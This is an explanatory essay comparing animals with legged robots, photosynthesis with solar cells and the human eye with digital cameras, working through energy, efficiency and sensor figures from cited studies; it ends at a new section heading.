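Resting muscle uses roughly 0.6 watts per kilogram. Over a year that comes to about 19 MJ per kilogram, nearly twice the energy it took to grow the muscle. A motor uses no energy when it is switched off, but it needs a mechanic when it wears out.

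Motors have higher specific power than muscles, but often only briefly. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that the actuators of small robots had on average 340% higher power density than those of animals. These were peak values, which a motor can sustain only until it overheats.

Motors are also at their best when they spin fast and push weakly, whereas legs need large forces at low speed. Burden and colleagues find that muscle produces two to five times as much torque (turning force) per kilogram as a motor without gears. Gears can close this gap, but they bring problems of their own. The heat that a motor's coils give off while it produces a torque τ at a joint is

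heat = (τ / (N·k))²

where N is the gear ratio and k, the motor constant, is the torque that the motor produces per square root of a watt of heat. Doubling the gear ratio cuts this heat to a quarter. But it also makes the spinning part of the motor four times as hard to accelerate from the leg's side, so the foot hits the ground as if it were heavier and loses more energy on each step.

In *RAIBO2*, Lee, Youm and colleagues (2025) measured where the energy goes in a four-legged robot designed around this trade-off. At 3 metres per second the robot used about 300 watts. The motors turned 41% of it into heat and their electronics another 27%. Friction, slipping and foot impacts took 23%, and the computer and other devices took the rest. The motors and their electronics therefore lost about two-thirds of the energy, although motors can be 90% efficient. A motor reaches that figure when it turns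 quickly under a suitable load. In a leg it spends much of its time holding up weight while hardly turning, so, like an arm holding a suitcase, it uses energy to produce force but does little mechanical work.

### Fat against batteries

A factory robot can take its electricity from the wall, but a robot that travels has to carry it. Burden and colleagues estimate that fat provides about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries. The motor's higher efficiency makes up for some of this:

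- A kilogram of fat tissue is about 90% fuel and holds about 35 MJ. Metabolism turns 70% of that into ATP and muscle turns 30% of the ATP's energy into work, which leaves 7.4 MJ.
- A kilogram of battery with a fiftieth of the useful energy supplies about 0.5 MJ. A 90% efficient motor turns that into 0.44 MJ of work.

Fat's advantage over batteries therefore shrinks from 50-fold to about 17-fold. It would be about fivefold with batteries as good as those in the Zephyr drone. A more efficient motor could hardly narrow the gap, since the motor already loses only a tenth of the energy it receives.

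Petrol, by contrast, provides slightly more work per kilogram than fat, even with the weight of the tank included. Burden and colleagues credit fat with more than twice the delivered energy of petrol, but they compare the ATP that metabolism delivers with the movement that an engine delivers. Muscle wastes about 70% of the energy in that ATP when turning it into movement.

Batteries can release energy faster than animals can, and a robot can swap an empty battery for a full one, while an animal has to digest food. According to Burden and colleagues, the rate at which people can take in food limits a 100-day run to about 40 kilometres a day. Relative to its weight, a petrol tank takes in energy about ten times as fast as a charging battery or a gut.

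### Why animals outran robots

Burden and colleagues asked why, in 2024, animals still ran better than robots of every size. They first compared whole runners and found that animals had better range, agility and robustness (the ability to keep going when the ground changes or something breaks). They then divided runners into five subsystems and compared those.

| Subsystem | Where engineering leads | Where biology leads |
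|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram | Fat stores far more energy than batteries |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3–5 times as stiff as bone for its density and about 10 times as strong | Bone has a fine structure that resists cracks |
| Actuation | Motors have at least 10 times the peak power per kilogram | Muscle has more torque per kilogram than motors without gears |
| Sensing | Strain gauges can detect much smaller deformations | A human body has about 250,000 touch and stretch sensors, while robots have a handful |
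| Control | Signals travel with less than a thousandth of the delay in nerves | Brains have far more neurons and connections |

At least in robots above about a kilogram, the engineered parts matched or beat the biological ones, with few exceptions. Insect-sized robots have worse parts. Burden and colleagues imagined a runner that combined the best of both, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over its body and fast electronic wiring. They suspect that engineers could not make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where nothing broke. They conclude, by elimination, that animals run better because of how their parts work together.

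They name four obstacles to building robots that are as well integrated:

1. Engineers have no good measures of agility and robustness, so they cannot easily tell whether a change in design helps.
2. Improving one part can make another worse, as with gears and foot impacts.
3. Parts behave differently in combination, in ways that show up only after someone has put them together.
4. There are far too many possible combinations to try them all.

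Animals have been evolving for much longer than engineers have been building robots. Burden and colleagues estimate that there have been between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots. They also point out that engineers can copy an improvement from one robot to another, whereas evolution can't copy a better leg from cockroaches to cheetahs.

The argument has weak points. Burden and colleagues say that they found no principled way to average such different measures, so they chose representative animals and machines and judged the results informally. No one ran the simulation of the combined runner. Some of the gaps between biological and engineered parts are also large. A 50-fold difference in stored energy could explain most of the difference in range without any contribution from integration. The conclusion is more convincing for agility and robustness.

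### Legged robots since 2024

Robots have improved very quickly since the review, especially at running on flat ground. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours. By the end of August 2026, humanoids had beaten the human record at three distances.

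| Distance | Fastest humanoid robot | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The sprint times are in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) and Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), and the half-marathon time is in China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

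However, people are slow for their size. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve fitted to the top speeds of 171 mammal species, which gives about 60 kilometres an hour for a 36 kg mammal. The team's four-legged robot, BP2, also weighs 36 kg and reached 39 kilometres an hour outdoors.

#### Better use of the same motors

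BP2 is good evidence that integration matters. Its hind-leg motors peaked at 1,620 and 1,765 watts, about the same as the reported 1,706 watts for HOUND, the previous electric record holder. Yet BP2's top speed is 10.74 metres per second, compared with HOUND's 6.5. Weight times speed, divided by maximum motor power, is 1.475 for BP2 and between 0.6 and 0.8 for most four-legged robots.

The design is based on Christiaan Huygens's observation in 1665 that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. Each pendulum pulled on the beam and so passed energy to the other. Legs can affect each other through the body in the same way. At 10 metres per second, a thigh swinging backwards must reverse so quickly that it needs about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times what BP2's motor can produce. In Tao and colleagues' model, forces from the moving body and the other limbs supply much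 of the rest. The effect is stronger with heavy legs, which cheetahs and greyhounds also have, although designers usually make legs as light as possible.

Light legs may still be better for saving energy. RAIBO2's leg mechanisms make up only 10% of its weight, and it is among the most efficient legged robots so far. The humanoids' progress is also harder to credit to integration alone, because the developer of Tiangong Ultra, which holds the 100-metre record, changed the robot's motors as well as its body and control software.

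#### Energy and endurance

RAIBO2 completed a marathon in 4 hours and 20 minutes on a single charge, using 1,280 watt-hours. Its cost of transport was 0.25, which Lee and colleagues compare with 0.37 for a human. But the robot's figure counts electricity from the battery, while the human's counts energy from food. Including the charging, grid and gas-fired power station losses assumed above raises the robot's figure to about 0.60. For its weight, RAIBO2 therefore uses less stored energy than a person to travel the same distance, but more fuel. Its largest battery would take it about 67 kilometres, a distance that a 70 kg person could walk on less than half a kilogram of fat.

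An older walking robot, Ranger, did even better on a smooth track, with a minimum cost of transport of 0.19 according to *Zippy* (2025). It covered 65 kilometres on one charge, but Burden and colleagues note that a small rock could have tripped it. RAIBO2's course, by contrast, had slopes of up to 18 degrees.

Humanoid robots seem to use much more energy. In simulations from *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026), a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second had a cost of transport of 0.665, counting only the mechanical work at its joints. Inline skates cut that to 0.326, for the same reason that a bicycle makes travel more efficient for a person.

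At high speed, a robot overheats before its battery runs out. On a treadmill, BP2 ran at more than 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, while its hottest motor warmed by about 1.8 °C per second. As a motor heats up, its magnets weaken and the resistance of its coils rises, so it produces less torque while the robot still needs all of it. No human could match that run, since the 400-metre record averages only 9.3 metres per second. Heat also affects how robots move. A developer quoted in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) explained that swinging the arms overheated one humanoid's shoulders over 400 metres. During training in simulation, it learned to run with its hands in front of its face instead.

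#### Starting, stopping and rough ground

Robots still accelerate slowly. BP2 ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, one second behind a professional sprinter, and it lost nearly all of that second in the first five metres. A sports scientist interviewed by AsiaOne estimated that Usain Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before Tiangong Ultra.

Robots do worse at stopping. The day before its record, Tiangong Ultra finished a run in 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over, with sparks flying from its waist. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the fall raised harder questions than the speed did. He asks whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, and recover from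 mistakes and carry on working. Sprinting on a flat track tests none of these abilities. Animals run through mud, snow and rubble, and some lizards and insects can shed a limb and still get away.

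## Are solar cells better than photosynthesis?

A typical solar panel turns a little over 20% of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while crops rarely store more than 1% of a year's sunlight as plant matter. The gap narrows if the panel's electricity has to be turned into fuel, and almost closes if the end product is animal feed. A square metre of panel also takes roughly 2,500 times as much energy to make as a square metre of leaf, although the panel lasts for decades and gathers about ten times as much energy each day.

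Most people expect plants to be more efficient than solar cells. When the photosynthesis researcher Robert Blankenship shows audiences a cornfield and a solar array and asks which harvests sunlight better, they always vote for the corn, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Turning plants into power houses*.

### From sunlight to plant matter

A plant uses light to pull electrons out of water. The electrons, along with ATP made on the way, then drive the Calvin cycle, a series of reactions that turns carbon dioxide (CO₂) into sugar. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated the smallest possible energy loss at each step for C3 and C4 plants with leaves at 30 °C. Wheat, rice, soybean and most other crops are C3 plants, whose first product from CO₂ has three carbon atoms. Maize, sorghum and sugar cane are C4 plants, which first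 make a four-carbon molecule.

| Share of the sunlight's energy left after each loss | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths the plant can't use | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Reflection, and light passing through the leaf | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Extra energy of blue light, lost as heat | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Conversion of light to sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| The plant's own respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

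Plants can use only light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, which carries roughly half of the sun's energy. A photon (particle of light) at the blue end has 75% more energy than one at the red end, but chlorophyll loses the difference as heat before any chemistry starts.

The conversion to sugar loses about two-thirds of the remaining energy. Thermodynamics allows at most 63% of a red photon's energy to do useful work. A C3 plant needs at least eight photons to convert each molecule of CO₂ to sugar. For every mole of CO₂, these photons supply 874 kilojoules of useful work, and the resulting sugar holds 477 kilojoules.

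Photorespiration happens because rubisco, the slow enzyme that captures CO₂, sometimes binds oxygen instead. The plant must then use energy to recycle the product, which takes almost half of the energy a C3 plant had left. Slattery and Ort (2021), in *Photosynthesis*, suggest that rubisco has poor selectivity because it evolved when the air had plenty of CO₂ and little or no oxygen. C4 plants avoid most of this loss by concentrating CO₂ around the enzyme. Pumping the CO₂ raises their minimum from eight photons to 12 per CO₂ molecule, but in warm conditions the benefit outweighs the extra energy used.

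When researchers in Illinois raised the CO₂ concentration around field-grown soybeans from 380 to 550 parts per million, the plants converted light into biomass 19% more efficiently and yielded 15% more seed. The 4.6% maximum for C3 plants assumes 387 parts per million. The atmospheric concentration has since risen by about a tenth, so the maximum should now be slightly higher.

### What crops achieve in the field

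Those maxima assume that a leaf can use all the light it absorbs, which is nearly true only in dim light. According to Zhu and colleagues, leaves use more than 80% of the photons they absorb in low light, but under 10% in full sun. In C3 leaves, photosynthesis stops speeding up at about a quarter of full sunlight, because rubisco and the reactions after it can't keep pace. The leaf must release the excess as heat or be damaged. In a dense crop, the top leaves waste light while those below them don't get enough.

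Slattery and Ort (2015), in *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency*, combined 164 studies of crops growing under little stress. They gave efficiencies as a share of the usable light that the crop absorbed. Multiplying by 0.487 converts these roughly to shares of full sunlight:

- 1.4–1.7% for C3 legumes, such as soybean
- 1.8–2.0% for other C3 crops
- 2.2–2.4% for C4 food crops
- 2.4–3.2% for biofuel crops

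A few plants do better. Zhu and colleagues report efficiencies equivalent to about 3.8% of full sunlight for an Amazonian grass and for *Miscanthus*, a tall grass grown for fuel.

Photosynthesis is less efficient over a whole year, since many fields have no green leaves for months. *Miscanthus* converts light about as well as maize does, but in the American Midwest it produced 60% more biomass. Its leaves covered the ground four weeks earlier and lasted four weeks longer. Crops typically store no more than 1% of a year's sunlight in harvestable biomass, while microalgae in bioreactors store about 3%, according to *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011).

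### What limits a solar cell

In a silicon cell, a photon with enough energy knocks an electron loose, and the cell's structure steers that electron into a circuit. The minimum energy is the band gap, which for silicon is about 1.12 electronvolts. The longest wavelength that a cell can use, in nanometres, is

longest wavelength = 1,240 / band gap in electronvolts

For silicon this is about 1,100 nanometres, so a panel can use a lot of infrared light that a leaf can't.

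In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency possible for a cell made from one light-absorbing material. For silicon, the losses are roughly as follows:

1. About a fifth of the sunlight's energy arrives in photons below the band gap, which pass straight through.
2. About a third turns to heat, because each photon frees only one electron and any energy above the band gap is wasted. A 400-nanometre photon loses almost two-thirds of its energy this way.
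3. Some of the freed electrons fall back and emit light, as they must in any material that absorbs light. This loss, together with the heat the cell gives off, keeps its voltage well below the band gap.

About 32% of the energy in sunlight remains, which is the Shockley–Queisser limit. Silicon cells also unavoidably lose energy when an electron that falls back passes its energy to another electron instead of emitting light. This lowers their limit to about 29.4%.

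Engineers have almost reached the efficiency limit for single-junction silicon cells. *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (pv magazine, 2025) lists a record of 27.81%. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi raised it to 28.29% in September 2026, and a German research institute confirmed the result, according to *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026). This is 96% of the limit, whereas the average crop reaches less than half of its own limit, even in good conditions. Panels on sale are less efficient, typically around 22%.

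Adding a second material can take a solar cell past the single-material limit. In a tandem cell, a thin layer of perovskite (a family of crystals that are easy to deposit as films) converts blue and green light to electricity at a high voltage and lets red and infrared light through to the silicon underneath. The efficiency of LONGi's best tandem cell rose from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). The company also reported 34.3% for a cell of 261 square centimetres, close to commercial size. But perovskites break down faster than silicon in heat and moisture, so these records don't yet show that a tandem panel would produce more electricity over its lifetime than a silicon panel.

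Plants also have two light-absorbing systems that work in series, but both absorb nearly the same colours. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this overlap cuts efficiency almost in half, compared with a pair that divided the spectrum between them. They propose re-engineering one of the two to absorb light out to about 1,100 nanometres, which would make photosynthesis work more like a tandem solar cell.

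### Counting the cost of storage

A panel's electricity is gone unless someone uses it at once or stores it, while a plant's sugar, starch and wood can keep for months or years. To allow for this, Blankenship and colleagues imagined using the electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They chose hydrogen because splitting water takes almost exactly as much energy per electron as making carbohydrate from CO₂ and water. For a panel that is 18% efficient, a yearly average of 95% of peak efficiency and an 80% efficient electrolyser (the device that splits the water), the result is

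0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.14

A mismatch between the voltages of the panels and the electrolyser could reduce efficiency by another 20–30%, to 10–11%. That is still about ten times the yearly figure for crops. During their fastest growth, C3 crops reach 3.5% and C4 crops 4.3%, so making hydrogen is then only two to three times as efficient. With a modern 22% panel and the same losses, the efficiency of making hydrogen would be about 12.5%.

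The physical limits are also closer together than the efficiencies achieved in practice. Blankenship and colleagues put the limit at about 24% for a realistic device that splits water with one light-absorbing material, and about 12% for making glucose by photosynthesis. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from losses in living plants, including photorespiration, upkeep, leaves saturated with light and short growing seasons.

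Hydrogen is easier to make than sugar because it doesn't require collecting carbon from air, which is only about 0.04% CO₂. It is also a bulky gas, and compressing it takes energy. The plant's efficiency already accounts for the energy it spent on growing, while the panel's leaves out the energy used to make it. Spread over 30 years, the manufacturing energy estimated below would only lower a panel's efficiency from 20% to about 19%.

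The area of land matters more than the area of the panels. In *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021) compared the yearly electricity from 628 solar farms with all the sunlight falling on their sites. The median farm converted 4.9% of that sunlight into electricity. Gaps between the rows of panels account for much of the shortfall, and heat, dirt and the electronics cause further losses. A crop covers nearly all of its field, so a solar farm's lead over crops is about fivefold per hectare, before counting storage losses. Farms with newer panels should do better.

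### Fuel and food from solar electricity

Solar electricity can also be used to make methanol, a liquid fuel that is much easier to keep in a tank than hydrogen. Leger and colleagues estimate that making methanol from hydrogen and CO₂ would preserve about 55% of the electricity's energy. At a typical solar farm, the methanol would hold 2.7% of the energy in the sunlight on the land, minus the energy needed to capture the CO₂. This is about three times what a crop stores.

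Their main question was whether solar electricity could produce food. In the system they analysed, bacteria feed on hydrogen, methanol or another simple compound made with the electricity, and the bacteria themselves become the food. The overall efficiency is the product of several steps:

sunlight to feed = solar farm × fuel production × bacterial growth × share of electricity left for making fuel

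The last term is needed because part of the electricity has to run the equipment that captures CO₂, makes nutrients, stirs and cools the tanks and dries the product. For the best methanol route, the figures are about

0.049 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.008

The resulting efficiency is 0.8%, about the same as a crop's yearly efficiency at producing harvestable biomass. For human food it is only 0.4%, because the process keeps only the bacteria's protein. The whole bacteria contain too much nucleic acid for people to eat safely.

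The system still produces much more protein per hectare than farming does. Leger and colleagues calculate that one hectare in a sunny place could yield 15 tonnes of protein a year, enough for more than 500 people. A hectare of soybeans yields 1.1 tonnes, enough for 40. Bacteria are more than half protein and can grow all year, whereas a soybean plant puts only about a third of its biomass into beans. The lead in calories is smaller, at two to four times the yield of animal feed crops in sunny regions.

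These comparisons favour the bacteria in some ways. The soybean yield is a world average from real farms, while the bacterial yield combines data from solar farms with growth rates from laboratories. The bacterial yield also omits the energy needed to build the facilities. Leger and colleagues estimated a cost of $4–5 per kilogram of protein, compared with about $1 for soybean meal.

Later work has pointed to other advantages. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production* notes that some microbes can take nitrogen directly from the air, which would save the energy used to make fertiliser. *Microbial Proteins*, a review, reports that microbial protein takes 10–100 times less land than livestock, but much of that difference arises because animals use up most of the energy in their feed.

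Systems that use solar power to make protein replace only part of photosynthesis. Panels capture the light and electrolysers split the water, but living cells still build the protein. The bacteria that grow on hydrogen use the same Calvin cycle as plants.

### Build cost and payback time

Leaves have their clearest advantage over solar panels in build cost, though the two estimates given here both overstate it. In an informal survey, Christiano estimated that solar panels take roughly 10,000 times as long as plants to repay the energy used to make them. Some rough notes on the same comparison put the difference in build cost per unit of area at roughly a million times.

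#### The panel

Christiano started from a price of $1 per watt for a large solar installation. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours. One watt of panel would need 20,000 hours of full sun to generate that much, so with five such hours a day, the payback time is 4,000 days. But the dollar also pays for wages, land, permits and profit, so this method counts a lot of spending that isn't on energy.

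Life-cycle assessments instead add up the fuel and electricity used at each stage, from purifying the silicon to mounting the panel. For modern silicon systems, a reasonable round figure is 2,000 megajoules (MJ) per square metre, with most estimates within a factor of two. A 20% efficient panel with five hours of full sun a day generates 1 kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 MJ, per square metre. Its payback time is therefore

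2,000 / 3.6 = about 560 days

This calculation counts a joule of electricity as equal to a joule of fuel. If the electricity replaces power from a 40%-efficient power station, each joule of electricity saves 2.5 joules of fuel, and the payback time falls to about 220 days. Christiano's figure is therefore 7 to 18 times too high.

Christiano compared the 4,000 days with half a day, the supposed doubling time of the fastest water plants. Revising only the 4,000 days shrinks the gap from 8,000-fold to between 440- and 1,100-fold. Half a day is probably too short, since even the fastest duckweeds (tiny floating plants) take more than a day to double. Using a doubling time of 1.3 days for the plants reduces the gap further, to between 170- and 430-fold.

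#### The leaf

The notes give the size of a standard panel as 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, and its area as about 10 square metres. The correct area is

60 × 0.156 × 0.156 = 1.46 square metres

A panel of that size weighs about 18 kilograms, or 12.4 kilograms per square metre. Rice leaves have a dry mass of 20–50 grams per square metre, so the panel is about 350 times as heavy for its area, not 50 times. This correction favours the leaf, but most of the panel's weight is glass and frame. The silicon weighs only about 350 grams per square metre.

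The estimate of the energy needed to build the leaf has two further errors. It uses a mass of 40 grams for 10 square metres of leaf, but at 20–50 grams per square metre the mass would be 200–500 grams. It also applies the food energy of fresh spinach, about 0.2 kilocalories per gram, to this dry mass, although fresh spinach is mostly water. Zhu and colleagues use 17 kilojoules per gram for the dry matter of soybean plants other than the seeds, about 20 times as much.

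Making leaf tissue also takes more energy than the tissue contains, so 23 kilojoules per gram is a fairer figure for the energy needed to build it. At 35 grams per square metre, that comes to 0.8 MJ. The panel's 2,000 MJ is then about 2,500 times as much, down from 4 million times in the original estimate, mostly because the leaf figure has been revised.

| Measure | Original gap | Reworked gap |
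|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Panel about 10 times better | About 10 times better, even with storage as hydrogen |
| Mass per area | Panel 50 times heavier | About 350 times heavier |
| Payback time | Panel 8,000 times longer | 170–1,100 times longer |
| Build energy per area | Panel 4 million times higher | About 2,500 times higher |

With the old leaf figure, a leaf would take about a minute to store the energy used to build it, which is hard to reconcile with plants needing at least half a day to double. With the new figure, a square metre of leaf at 2% efficiency stores 0.36 MJ on a day with five hours of full sun, so it takes a little over two days to store the 0.8 MJ used to build it.

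#### Lifetime and growth

Needing little energy to build is less of an advantage if the device soon needs replacing. A leaf that lasts 60 days returns about 27 times the energy used to build it. A panel that lasts 30 years returns about 20 times, or about 50 times if its electricity replaces power from a fuel-burning station. The leaf's figure overstates the plant's return, because a plant also has to build stems and roots, and its leaves shade one another. Over a full lifetime, panels therefore return at least roughly as much energy as leaves for each unit used to build them.

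Plants can still multiply much faster than solar panels. Duckweed can double in a day or two with nothing but light, water, air and dissolved nutrients. A set of solar panels would take between five months and a little over a year to double, even if all its electricity went into making more panels and the factories, mines and workers were already in place.

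## Are cameras better than eyes?

Cameras now match or beat the human eye on most single measures. Good sensors catch a larger share of the light that reaches them, take pictures faster and record a wider range of brightness in one view. But these results come from different sensors, while one eye does fairly well on all of them and uses very little power. In the best-known comparison, published in 2011, digital cameras were 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude behind the eye. Part of that gap came from generous figures for the eye, and newer sensors have closed much of the rest.

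### From photons to signals

The retina has two main kinds of light-detecting cell, rods for dim light and cones for colour and detail. In a rod, a photon changes the shape of a protein called rhodopsin. The rhodopsin activates a chain of enzymes, each of which acts on many molecules, and the chain closes channels in the cell's membrane. The current through the membrane drops, and the rod releases less of the chemical it uses to signal to the next layer of cells. Cones work similarly but must absorb hundreds of photons to respond, according to *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*.

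The retina also condenses what it detects. It has about 126 million rods and cones, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Stanford's *Vision* explains that each cell that sends signals down the nerve compares the outputs of half a dozen to several hundred photoreceptors. The cell fires when the overall brightness changes, or when the centre of its patch differs from the surroundings.

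In an image sensor, a photon frees an electron in silicon, as it does in a solar cell. Each pixel collects electrons for a set exposure time, and a circuit then measures the charge and turns it into a number. A full pixel can't register any more light, and the circuit's own noise hides very faint light. The ratio of these two limits is the sensor's dynamic range, which engineers give in decibels (dB):

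dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(brightest signal / faintest signal)

A pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons and has noise equivalent to 2 electrons has a dynamic range of 5,000 to 1, or 74 dB. Every 20 dB is a factor of 10.

### Skorka and Joseph's comparison

Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, compared 24 image sensors with the eye on eight parameters. Four are power consumption, visual field, spatial resolution and temporal resolution. The other four describe signal and noise, and include dynamic range and the dark limit, the dimmest light at which the device still works properly. The values for the eye came from experiments with observers and cadavers. Since a sensor alone isn't a camera, Skorka and Joseph assumed each one had an ideal lens.

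Each camera's score was its largest gap behind the eye on any one parameter, in orders of magnitude. A camera that equals the eye on seven parameters but is 100 times worse on the eighth scores 2. The scores ranged from 1.6 to 4.5, so each camera's weakest parameter was between 40 and about 30,000 times worse than the eye's. Dynamic range and the dark limit were the most common weak points.

Low power consumption was one of the eye's strengths. Skorka and Joseph estimated that the retina uses about 3 milliwatts and the whole eye less than 10 milliwatts.

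They suspected that the gap came from how the two are built. The retina has several layers of cells, while most image sensors at the time had all their circuits in a single layer, so adding circuitry to a pixel left less room for catching light. They suggested stacking layers of electronics, which manufacturers have since done.

### Generous figures for the eye

Skorka and Joseph credited the eye with its best value on each parameter, but an eye can't reach all these values in the same place or at the same time.

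Resolution is the clearest case. At the centre of its gaze, the eye can make out about 60 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree, which would take 120 pixels per degree. If vision were that sharp across a field of 150 by 120 degrees, the eye would need

150 × 120 × 120² = about 260 million pixels

That is twice the number of photoreceptors and 260 times the number of optic nerve fibres. In fact, resolution falls steeply away from the centre of vision, and people compensate by moving their eyes.

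The figure for dynamic range has a larger effect on the scores. Skorka and Joseph used 126 dB for the eye. The eye can cover over 12 orders of magnitude, or 240 dB, if it has time to adapt, according to *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints*, but adapting takes from a few seconds to more than half an hour. Within a single scene, light from the bright parts scatters inside the eye and hides detail in the dark parts. Jiang and Fairchild (2021), in *Preliminary Result on the Direct Assessment of Perceptible Simultaneous Luminance Dynamic Range*, directly measured the range observers could see within a single scene and found a maximum of about 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 66 dB. Earlier, indirect estimates ranged from 2 to 3.7 orders.

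A sensor with a dynamic range of 70 dB is 2.8 orders of magnitude behind the eye if the eye's range is taken as 126 dB, but slightly ahead if it is taken as 66 dB. The lower figure slightly understates the eye's range in practice, because the eye partly adapts as someone looks from a dark corner to a bright window. But a camera can also change its exposure between pictures.

Scattered light is also a reason to be careful about assuming an ideal lens. Jiang and Fairchild measured whole eyes, including their glare, while manufacturers quote dynamic range for the sensor alone. A real lens scatters light too, so a camera with a 120 dB sensor will often record less than 120 dB.

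Skorka and Joseph set the eye's dark limit at 0.001 candelas per square metre, a measure of how bright a surface looks, because people can't recognise colours below that. This is generous to the eye, because vision becomes blurrier and slower long before light gets that dim. But it also leaves out some of the eye's range, since the rods can still make out large shapes in black and white in light about a thousand times dimmer.

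### Scoring by the weakest parameter or by the product

In the informal survey, Christiano used the same data but multiplied the gaps, reasoning that a designer can often trade one parameter for another, for example by halving a camera's frame rate to save power. By this measure, most of the cameras were about 6 orders of magnitude behind the eye. The most balanced one, a 2003 camera from the chipmaker Atmel, was 4 to 5 orders behind. Christiano thought these figures overstated the eye's advantage, for some of the reasons above, and settled on a best guess of about 3 orders of magnitude.

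The Atmel camera used roughly 10 times as much power as the eye and had a tenth of its temporal resolution and a hundredth of its precision. If it tied with the eye on the other five parameters, three reasonable rules for comparing the two would give very different results.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | How far the camera is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest parameter | 100 | 100 times (2 orders of magnitude) |
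| Product of the gaps | 10 × 10 × 100 | 10,000 times (4 orders) |
| Geometric mean of all eight | 10,000^(1/8) | 3 times (0.5 orders) |

Judging a camera by its weakest parameter makes sense if the camera has to replace an eye completely, since sharp pictures in daylight don't help someone driving at night. But this leaves out everything the camera does better. Multiplying the parameters includes those strengths, but it can count one fault twice. Suppose two cameras saturate at the same brightness, and one has 100 times worse noise in the dark. Its dark limit is 100 times worse, and so is its dynamic range, which depends on the dark limit. Multiplying the two makes that camera look 10,000 times worse.

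Also, not all the parameters trade off evenly. Photons arrive at random, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a bright image grows with the square root of the number of photons collected. Raising that ratio 10-fold takes 100 times as much light. A fairer method would compare the power that an eye and a camera need for the same job.

### Detecting single photons

In the 1940s, experimenters showed faint flashes to people who had spent a long time in the dark. The faintest flashes they could see activated only a few rods. *Human Visual System as a Double-Slit Single Photon Interference Sensor* reports that the light covered about 350 rods. If seven photons land at random among 350 rods, the chance that any two hit the same one is about 6%. So each rod must have responded to a single photon, and later recordings from individual rods confirmed this.

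It is less certain that a person can notice one photon. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a quantum light source that could send exactly one photon to the eye. Participants had to say which of two moments had contained it. They were right 51.6% of the time, and 60% of the time when they felt most confident. Both results are better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a detector this inaccurate would be of little use on its own.

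The retina seems to discard most single-photon signals because many of them are false. Heat occasionally activates rhodopsin in complete darkness, producing the same signal in the rod as a real photon would. This happens in each rod about once every two or three minutes, but the eye's 120 million rods together produce nearly a million false signals a second. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* explains that one of the retina's two main pathways filters out almost all single-photon responses, true and false. It also reports that estimates of the fewest activated rhodopsins a person can detect range from a few to several tens.

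Engineers have built single-photon detectors too. The most common type in cameras is the single-photon avalanche diode, or SPAD. As *Fast Vision in the Dark* (2025) describes it, each pixel works in three steps:

1. A circuit holds the diode at such a high voltage that one freed electron can set off an avalanche of others.
2. The avalanche produces a clear electrical pulse, which the pixel records as a 1.
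3. The circuit briefly lowers the voltage to stop the avalanche, and the pixel is ready again.

The best SPADs can time a photon's arrival to within 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but they can't distinguish one photon from several arriving at the same moment. Heat also triggers false signals, much more often in most SPADs than in a rod.

SPADs detect a larger share of light than eyes do. According to *96 kHz on-sky imaging on an adaptive optics system* (2026), one that astronomers tested on a telescope detects up to 42% of photons at its best wavelength. Good conventional sensors convert more than 80%. *Towards an Analytical Age-Dependent Model of Contrast Sensitivity Functions* gives 2–3% for cones, but the eye's figures depend on the method. The flash experiments imply that about 10% of the photons reaching the eye activate a rod. Measurements on the whole eye include losses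 in the lens and the fluid behind it, whereas the sensors' figures exclude losses in the camera lens.

### Stacked sensors, photon counters and event cameras

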